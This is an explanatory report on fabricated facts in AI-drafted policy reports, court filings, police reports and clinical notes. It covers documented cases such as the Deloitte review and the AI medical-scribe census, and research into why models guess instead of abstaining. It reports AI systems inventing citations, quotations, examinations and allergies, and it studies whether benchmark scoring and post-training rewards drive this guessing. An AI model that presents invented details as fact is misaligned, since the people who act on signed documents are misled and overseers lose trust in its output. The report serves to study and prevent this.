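# Preventing fabricated facts in AI-generated institutional documents: verification, citation and the limits of human review

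## What is a fabricated fact in an institutional document?

An institutional document is a formal text that an organisation issues or a professional signs, and that other people use to make decisions. Examples include policy papers, court filings, police reports, clinical notes and studies that a government buys from a consultancy. A document's source record is the material its author should have worked from, such as a transcript, a case file, a dataset or a set of cited works. Many authors now draft these documents with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some have published or filed texts containing studies, quotations and events that nobody can trace to any source.

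A fabricated fact is a specific statement (a source, quotation, event, name or figure) that a document presents as true but that nothing in the record or the world supports. Most researchers write "hallucination" instead, but they use that word for several different failures. "Fabricated" does not imply intent to deceive, since the person who signs the document may not know that the detail is false. Fabrications can also occur without AI. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) discusses an academic paper that nobody ever published but that had 43 citations in Google Scholar, and notes that such ghost references predate language models.

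### Why a false detail does unusual harm here

A police report is generally the only written record of an arrest or a car crash, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, so its readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Prosecutors use it to decide whether to charge, and insurers use it to assess liability. Officers rely on it when they testify months or years later, so an invented detail can be repeated in sworn testimony. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the law professor Ferguson (2025) adds that police reports are also used in pretrial detention and plea bargaining. He is most concerned with misdemeanours and low-level felonies, where hardly anyone investigates further and the first account is likely to stand.

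An opponent in court can look up the cases that a filing cites, but this takes time and often money. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without a lawyer lack access to the commercial databases that hold many decisions. Checking is probably easiest in science, because a cited paper either exists or does not, and large indexes list the ones that do. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such indexes to check 111 million references, and still found that false ones were spreading. No comparable index exists for factual claims in policy memos or clinical notes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues infer that errors there are likely more common and less likely to be corrected, which seems plausible, though they measured only scientific papers.

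Later documents also repeat fabrications from earlier ones. In June 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of those cases to his ruling as an exhibit. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, copied its full text into their collections, with live links to further invented cases, then removed it within days. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), only one other court had cited the fake case three years later, and that court was writing about invented cases. That is encouraging, but the judge had stamped the exhibit with a warning. By contrast, nothing labels the non-existent papers that Zhao and colleagues found in growing numbers on Google Scholar. These papers have their own entries because other papers cite them, so a reader who searches for the title finds what looks like confirmation.

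### The kinds of error

The examples in this list are invented. Suppose a council commissions a review of falls at a care home, and the reviewer's file contains an incident log, an interview with the manager and one published study of corridor lighting.

- A source that does not exist: the review cites a 2021 paper on night lighting and falls that nobody wrote.
- A real source that does not support the claim: the review cites the lighting study as proof that brighter corridors halve the number of falls, but its authors measured only electricity costs.
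- A false quotation: the manager said "we had looked at that corridor", and the review quotes her as saying "we knew that corridor was dangerous".
- An invented event or figure: the review describes a staff safety briefing on 3 March, of which the file holds no trace.
- An inference hardened into a fact: a carer noted that a resident's walking frame stood by the window, and the review states that the resident had refused to use it.
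- An omission: nine of the fourteen falls in the log happened with a single carer on duty, and the review leaves this out.

Lawyers have classified citation errors in the most detail, because judges keep having to describe them. Liu and colleagues identified five types in real American filings. A citation may match no case, combine one case's name with another's volume and page number, or give the right case but the wrong page. The quoted words may not appear in the decision, even if their sense does. Or the case may exist but not support the point. One citation can contain several of these errors. Other classifications differ. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, sorts errors into fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented material, while Lexis uses four types, and UNC Law Library concedes that no settled taxonomy exists. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026),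 a test of legal research reports written in Chinese, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether the report represents it faithfully, and whether it applies to the matter at hand.

Under any of these schemes, a checker who has found the source must still check citation support, which is whether the source says what the sentence citing it claims. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 numbered citations to Colombian legal provisions in answers from 15 models. Only 53.2% were correct, while 45.2% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim and 1.6% to a provision that did not exist. Someone who only confirmed that each source existed would therefore have missed nearly all of the errors. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. The models were answering test questions rather than producing finished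 filings, and the grader was itself a language model asked to find errors, which researchers call an LLM judge. But three legal experts who checked a sample by hand agreed with its verdicts on bad citations in 91% of cases, so the overall picture is probably right.

Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) describes a filing in a Colorado case from September 2026. Some of its citations correctly identified real cases but misdescribed their substance, and one described a holding as the opposite of the actual outcome. A quick search would have confirmed that the decisions existed, but only reading them would have exposed the errors.

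Hardened inferences are even more difficult to spot, because most of the sentence is true. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes an exercise at Carnegie Mellon University in which researchers told a drafting tool that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, without giving a reason. The draft report stated that the victim had refused transport, which a defence lawyer could use to help the defendant.

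Omissions belong in the list even though they are not fabricated facts, because a tool can lower its count of fabrications just by writing less. They also seem to be the more common fault in clinical notes. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in which doctors found 25 omissions and 2 hallucinations per 100 summaries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an older and larger count, covering 12,999 sentences, which found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Of those hallucinations, 44% could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

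*Beyond human ears*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, warns that some researchers count only false statements as hallucinations while others also count omissions and inconsistencies, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing. Whether something counts as an omission also depends on what the reader thinks the document should contain, and two competent doctors can disagree about that.

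### True to the record and true of the world

Suppose the log of an emergency call gives the time as 21:40, but the control room clock was ten minutes slow and the call actually came in at 21:50. A police report that gives the time as 21:40 matches the log but is wrong. If the report says 21:50 and nothing in the file supports that time, it is correct but contradicts the log.

Researchers who study summaries normally count the second report as the hallucination. *FaithBench* (2024) explicitly fails a summary that calls water odourless if the source passage says water has a smell. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls such details "factual hallucinations". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a third standard, the model's training data. If a model's training data ended in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the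 site of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination by their definition.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all of this under one scheme. Whoever evaluates a text must first fix three things: a reference *W* that settles what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a policy *P* for deciding which source wins when two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output *y*, which the model wrote in response to an input *x*, into a set of claims *C(y)*. A claim is one statement that someone can check on its own. Each claim *c* gets a value

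*T(x, c)* ∈ {true, false, unknown},

and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim comes out false. In their example, a news article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion against a forecast of $2.3 billion, and the summary has the company exceeding expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The figure is true and the comparison false, which is why it pays to check claims and not whole sentences. They also want "X is true" and "X is likely true" kept apart as different claims. An evaluator who merges the two will never notice a hardened inference.

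The value "unknown" causes trouble for institutional documents. If an evaluator checks the safety briefing of 3 March against the care-home file, the result is "unknown" unless the evaluator also assumes that the file is complete. The briefing is therefore not a hallucination under this definition, yet the council would read it as an established event. In a document that people act on, a specific detail without support has to count as an error until someone finds the support.

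Whether a statement should be checked first against the record or against the world depends on the document. A police report or clinical note should first match its record, so an officer who knows that the clock was slow should say so in the report instead of quietly changing the time. A policy paper makes claims about the world and cites sources as evidence, so a claim in it can be false or unsupported by its sources.

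### How a language model drafts text

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. LSE Data Science Institute's *Week 10*, a set of course slides, sets out the loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, with some randomness for variety, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small predictions:

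*P*(passage | prompt) = *P*(token 1 | prompt) × *P*(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The prompt is the user's instruction and any accompanying material that the model receives before it starts writing. After "The officer arrived at", a time of day is very likely to come next, and if the prompt contains no time, many different times will be about equally likely. Predicting the next word does not itself involve looking anything up. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence AI Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, warns that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases and instead predict the most likely combination of words.

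In retrieval, a search program looks through a chosen collection, such as a case file or a law library, and copies the passages that best match the request into the prompt before the model writes. This is one way of grounding a draft, which means making the model write from supplied sources instead of from what it absorbed in training. The retrieved passages make accurate statements more likely but don't guarantee them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, while a separate study put general-purpose models at 58% or more.

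When the sources lack a detail, the model can abstain or insert a placeholder instead of guessing. Abstaining means writing that it does not know or leaving the detail out. A placeholder is a marked gap, such as "[time of arrival: officer to complete]", which a person must fill from knowledge or records. Leaving a detail out keeps the page clean, but readers may not notice the omission, whereas a placeholder shows them that something is missing.

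### From record to sign-off

An AI system usually drafts the document from a record, and a person then checks the draft and signs it. In the most automated police systems, an officer uploads the recording from a body-worn camera, software transcribes the audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a report. The officer reads the draft, edits it as needed and signs it. Other systems start from facts the officer types in, or from a spoken interview. Hospital systems work in much the same way from a recorded consultation.

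Each step can introduce its own errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription requires fidelity to what people said, whereas turning a transcript into a clinical record requires judgment about what is relevant and what can safely be left out. A draft that is faithful to the transcript will repeat any mistakes in it. In Utah, a film playing in the background of a recording reportedly led to a police report that said the officer had turned into a frog. An audio recording also misses anything a patient showed without speaking.

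Policy papers and court filings are often not based on a recording. The author either gathers the sources first or asks the model to find them while it writes. If the model finds them, the claim and its supposed evidence come from the same process, and no source record exists before the draft. Someone then has to build that record by finding and reading each source.

A person, software or both may do the check. An entailment check tests whether a given passage makes a given claim true. Any checker's performance can be measured by its catch rate, which is the share of errors it finds, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of correct claims it wrongly flags. If a draft has 200 claims, 10 of them fabricated, and a reviewer flags 7 of the fabricated claims and 5 correct ones, the catch rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the false alarm rate is 5 out of 190, or about 2.6%. Both rates matter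 because a reviewer who flagged every claim would catch every error but leave just as many claims to check.

Sign-off makes a named person answerable for the text. That person has often read a fluent draft under time pressure and is then prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. In the example, three fabricated claims remain after review, and the person who signs is answerable for those too.

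## How do fabricated facts reach published documents, and who finds them?

The best documented case comes from Australia, where the government has released its letters about the matter. In December 2024 the employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, and paid the last instalment of the fee, apparently without noticing that some references were false.

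A journalist passed on a list of errors from a welfare academic on 22 August, according to letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released. NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report* names Christopher Rudge as the academic who first spotted them. Deloitte's report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages. She confirmed that neither existed, although she had written blog posts with similar titles. A third work, an article with a volume number and page range, also seemed not to exist. A fourth was real, but Deloitte gave it the wrong title and cited it in support of modular software design, although it was about the conditions attached to welfare payments. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

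Deloitte's staff apologised and told the employment department that the problem was limited to poorly transcribed citations. On 2 September the firm told the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI only for analysing computer code, and its deputy secretary complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was the cause. Completing citations looks like clerical work, which may be why nobody at Deloitte checked the results against the sources.

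Deloitte then ran a second review under its chief risk officer, corrected the footnotes and the case summary, and said its findings and recommendations were unchanged. They may well be sound, but if a report's conclusions stay the same after several of its sources are removed, they didn't depend much on those sources.

News reports often confuse Deloitte's refund with the full price of the review. The department demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive quotes a department spokesperson confirming a refund of over A$97,000 (about US$63,000). That is roughly 22% of the original contract, which was worth about A$440,000. The US$290,000 in some reports is the full price of the review in US dollars.

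### Other governments and consultancies

In May 2025 the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven studies cited in the White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health did not exist. The White House blamed formatting and posted a corrected version. That November *The Independent*, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, found references to non-existent papers in a health workforce plan that the Canadian province had bought from Deloitte.

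South Africa withdrew a national AI policy in which at least 6 of the 67 sources were false. At ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were faulty. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, counted only 5 sound citations among the 45 in a KPMG report. The shares of bad references range from about 5% to 89%, but they can't be used to rank the documents, because a footnote can be faulty due to a dead link even when its source is real. GPTZero also has a commercial reason to find many errors.

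An American case from 2026 shows how a false citation can fill a gap in the evidence. In June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told every organisation funded by its teen pregnancy programme to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how one's body works when healthy. The funding notices supported this with seven footnotes. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Kate Talmor, a lawyer for two counties and two organisations suing the department, looked them up and found that two of the articles appeared in no journal. Three had real authors but named journals that had never published them, and the nearest real articles did not support the claims. One of these had measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on adolescents' decisions about sex. Talmor did not challenge the other two footnotes.

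Judge Christopher Cooper quoted her findings in his opinion of 19 August, and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors. The law requires three quarters of the programme's money to go to projects that rigorous evaluation has already shown to work, yet the department's own notice conceded that hardly any standards for teaching body literacy existed. Crosscheck argues that the false citations therefore appeared where the law demanded evidence and there was none. This is plausible, since a model asked for studies that do not exist may invent them. However, this is only one document, and nobody outside the department knows how the false citations got into it.

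### Court filings and court orders

Fabricated facts have passed through law firms and courts, even though these have more layers of checking than most organisations. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who wrote a brief with the chatbot Claude. A law clerk caught several invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven more quotations that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them. The clerk's check had covered only the draft that Claude later rewrote.

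In a civil case in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides filed AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent decisions. The judge criticised the practice of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel (the lawyer who supports a colleague from elsewhere before a local court). The known cases involve firms of every size, according to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised in April 2026 for false citations.

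Judges have also issued orders containing fabricated facts. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge's order in Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, misidentified the parties, included invented passages of the law and relied on sworn statements from fictitious people. The judge acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the court record, but described the errors as "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court took the case away from that judge. An Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and had cited two non-existent cases in an order.

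Deloitte, the White House and the Mississippi judge all first explained their errors as clerical mistakes. West Midlands Police in England also gave an innocent explanation at first. The force's intelligence on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters included a football match that never took place, and the authorities then barred the supporters from a game in Birmingham. The chief constable told Members of Parliament that the error came from a Google search, but in January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft's Copilot. AI's role in that case and in Deloitte's came out only because somebody kept asking. When nobody does, a fabricated source is probably dismissed as a typing error.

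### How many court cases are there?

Damien Charlotin's database is the main count of court cases involving material invented by AI. It held 2,022 cases on 5 September 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 there on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American. Charlotin lists decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He also includes a few cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to list every false citation, and an entry does not necessarily mean that the court punished anyone.

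People without a lawyer account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The number of entries involving lawyers grew from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 117 of the lawyers' entries name the AI tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 mention a product sold specifically to lawyers.

The pattern is similar in Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers; the rest are mixed or unclear. In February 2025 he knew of two or three British cases. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so not every entry is a proven AI error. Neither list shows that people representing themselves make more errors per filing, because nobody knows how many of them use AI.

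LawDistrict, an online legal forms company, analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real ones and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader (2026). In the test of models on Colombian law, by contrast, nearly all the bad citations pointed to real provisions that did not support the claim. The tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but part of the gap probably arises because invented cases are easier to catch than misdescribed ones.

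Reports on the trend appear to conflict. Legal Reader counts 574 American cases in Charlotin's database from the first half of 2026, more than the 526 from all of 2025. The June report in *The Straits Times* cites an eightfold rise over twelve months. Keckley (2026) reports in *Law360* that a legal scholar found that cases worldwide fell in the second and third quarters of 2026.

Both can be true. If the first quarter of 2026 was very high, the first half could exceed the whole of 2025 even with a fall in the second quarter. The periods also differ, since the growth figures stop in June and the fall continues to September.

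Another complication is that some decisions are added to the database late. The database held about 712 decisions when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) appeared on 29 December 2025. By the time of *Commit or Abstain?*, in October 2026, the database held 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. The other 939 dated from earlier years, so more than 200 of them must have been added after the Bloomberg article appeared. A count for the last months of 2025 made at New Year would therefore have been too low, and the same is likely to be true of counts for the third quarter of 2026.

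As a rough check, the whole database grew by about 37 cases a week between 29 December and 5 September, and by about 32 a week over the following five weeks. That looks more like levelling off than collapse, though some of the additions are old cases. The steep growth of 2025 has probably ended, but it is too early to say that the problem is shrinking.

Even a real fall in the number of decisions would not prove that filings had become more accurate. Judges who see false citations every month may stop writing about them at length, and a passing mention does not qualify for the database. Better models could also explain the fall, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, found no steady improvement across eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, is no longer recent, so their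 result does not rule out progress during 2026.

### A count that does not wait for complaints

Court databases contain only the errors that somebody caught. The alternative is to search every document in a set. Fox, Markham and colleagues did this in *One note in three* (2026) for medical scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial products and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

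A language model went through every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of mistake on eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. The process left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Several findings can describe the same mistake, so the share of notes is a more reliable measure than the number of findings.

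Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. A doctor reading it later would assume a colleague had seen the rash. The products also recorded planned tests as already done. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not capture the patient's answer about allergies, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. Another doctor might then withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. When a patient's name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

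The researchers gave the products no patient records, but a hospital system would usually supply the name and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. This figure better fits a hospital whose scribe has access to its records, although the products would presumably still invent specific details to fill other gaps.

Both figures depend heavily on how strict the checking models were. When Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, models given the strict instruction confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors, while models given a lenient one confirmed 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error. The figure of "one note in three" therefore reflects one strict standard and should not be compared with a figure from another study.

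Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the researchers had mixed in 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those as genuine too, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Either the models were very strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags, and we can't tell which from these samples.

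The lead author lists an address at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output and so benefits if buyers worry about errors. The study tests none of Composo's products, and its authors have published every finding and instruction so that others can repeat the work. Their reports of individual errors are therefore easy to trust, but the headline percentage is harder to interpret.

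Notes written by clinicians also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' own notes on the same consultations. Their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. The census shows that AI scribes often make serious errors, but not how they compare with doctors. It also examined drafts that no clinician had yet reviewed, so it does not show how many of the errors would have reached a patient's file.

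### Do outsiders find most of them?

Outsiders found the errors in both Deloitte reports, the White House report and the teen pregnancy notices. These cases do not show how often internal review works, because they became known only after it had failed. When a colleague finds an invented source before publication, there is normally no scandal or court decision, and nobody adds the case to a list. The Louisiana clerk's successful check is on record only because the lawyer went on to file a second bad draft. In a collection of published errors, outsiders would look like the main finders even if insiders caught nine out of ten errors before publication.

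Outsiders seem to find the errors that reach published government and consultancy reports, though the evidence is a handful of prominent cases. Those cases may leave out errors that organisations find themselves, because an organisation that notices a bad footnote after publication can quietly replace the file, and such corrections would rarely make the news.

In court cases, it is unclear how often opponents find the errors and how often judges do. Vaquill's description of Charlotin's database lists columns for the court, the type of party, the tool, the errors and the outcome, but none for who noticed the error. Finding out would require reading the decisions one by one.

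The individual cases show that opposing lawyers can miss fabrications even when they have a strong incentive to find them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers learned of the false citations only after the court had demanded an explanation. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself discovered that many of the citations in a brief were wrong. According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, judges have begun to admonish lawyers who fail to report fake citations in the other side's filings. This suggests that opponents do not reliably catch them.

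The true number of false citations in court filings must be higher than Charlotin's database suggests, but nobody knows by how much. A false citation is counted only if someone notices it, the court addresses it in a decision, and that decision reaches Charlotin, who relies partly on other people to send cases in. If the parties settle first, or the lawyer withdraws the brief, there may be no decision to record. Clio points out that dividing the known cases by all court filings does not produce a useful rate, because most of those filings may have involved no AI. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a much better estimate, but nobody has done this yet.

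The people known to have found fabrications also had unusual advantages. Burton Crawford knew which books she had written, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. Most institutional documents have no reader with that kind of knowledge or motive. If the note of a telephone call records a physical examination, a patient who reads it could recognise that nobody had examined them, but the next doctor to open the file would have no way to tell.

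## Why does a language model invent a detail instead of leaving a gap?

Developers train a language model in two stages, and both contribute to fabrication. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token from a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue any passage but has not learned to act as an assistant. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by rewarding the answers they prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains what goes wrong at each stage. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, when the paper was published.

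### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to spell words that rarely appear there. Birthdays don't follow such patterns, and a model can't work out one person's birthday from a thousand other people's. If the date wasn't in the training text, the model can only produce a plausible guess. Many details in institutional documents are of this kind, such as the time an officer arrived, the page of a judgment on which a point appears, or the number of patients in a trial.

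Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model must be missing by using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose the training text held 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them were the only mention of that person's birthday. About one in five further statements would then concern somebody new. A base model imitates its training text, so it also produces birthdays for people whose birthdays were not in that text, and nearly all of these will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how much is missing, and the model may reproduce many of them correctly. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the text repeatedly.

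Their more general result compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and count as "valid" every statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. Then

*err* ≥ 2 × *err*(sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where *err* is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, *err*(sorting) is the share of the pile it puts on the wrong side, |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and pretraining tends to make *δ* small. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will missort about half the pile, and the formula then puts its error rate close to 100%.

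The result holds even if the training text contains no false statements, so cleaning up the text would not be enough. However, it applies to base models, whereas people draft documents with post-trained ones. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle bring a language model closer to this behaviour.

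### Why grading favours a guess

Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most are scored like an exam where a blank answer earns nothing but a guess might earn a mark. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below a fair answer that contained a fabrication.

Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor one that guesses more. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than the company's GPT-5-mini, so it would rank higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

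Kalai and colleagues propose charging for wrong answers and telling the model the price in advance. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, a guess then earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence it earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. If wrong answers cost nothing, the guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6, and even a guess at 1% confidence beats silence.

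In a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the effect when the questions gave no scoring rule. The paper reports the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts the share of wrong answers from it, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

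| Model | Correct, normally | Correct, with check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would fall in any ranking by accuracy.

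Telling the models about a penalty for wrong answers made them abstain more, but not nearly enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points and the models answered without the check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Objections to the account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that better incentives could fix the problem. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only continues text and represents which words go together, not what is true, so it cannot detect that it lacks a fact. Training it to write "I don't know" adds one more pattern of words but, in their view, gives it no sound basis for when to use that pattern. They say only an external checker can eliminate fabrication, and report that theirs, which compares claims with a structured store of facts,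 prevented all false answers in their tests.

Training a model to abstain does not give it the missing fact. But a checker that has the answers will catch wrong ones, so its success doesn't show that a model has no usable signal of its own ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. This helps only if a model abstains on the right questions, which researchers can test.

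A better objection, I think, is that Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing but don't show that this is why any particular model guesses. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This is some evidence that rewards can change how often a model guesses, but it doesn't show that the wrong rewards caused the guessing in the first place.

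Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared twelve publicly downloadable models at four stages of training to find where fabrication originates. He registered his predictions in advance and asked each model 900 questions on law, science and medicine. For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of post-training.

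Most of that rise came during supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns by imitating example answers. After this step, the odds of a fabrication were ten times those of the base model. They reached seventeen times after the next step, which trains the model on judgments of which answers are better, and then levelled off. This is some evidence against preference rewards being the main cause. Part of the rise also occurred because the base models put a citation in only 5% to 21% of their answers and so had few chances to invent one. Naboulsi's verdict on whether fake citations come from rewards is "possibly, but not proven".

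Incentives probably explain why fabrication has lasted, since developers who reduce it lose accuracy points on benchmarks. Models also seem to invent details because they imitate complete, confident answers, and changing the benchmarks would not directly undo that.

### How a model recognises a name

Researchers have found several useful signs in a model's internal activity that a fact is missing, although Ackermann and Emanuilov's account implies there should be none. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activity into many distinct patterns. Some patterns indicated whether the model recognised a person or thing as one it could recall facts about. By altering these patterns, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about unknown things where it would otherwise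 have refused. The patterns therefore helped cause the behaviour.

The tool had learned these patterns from a base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have repurposed an existing recognition system.

Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, as part of a wider project described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to IBM's summary, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default. When it recognises a name, "known entity" circuits switch off the refusal, sometimes wrongly. ht0324's review of the paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, whose name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the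 user wants.

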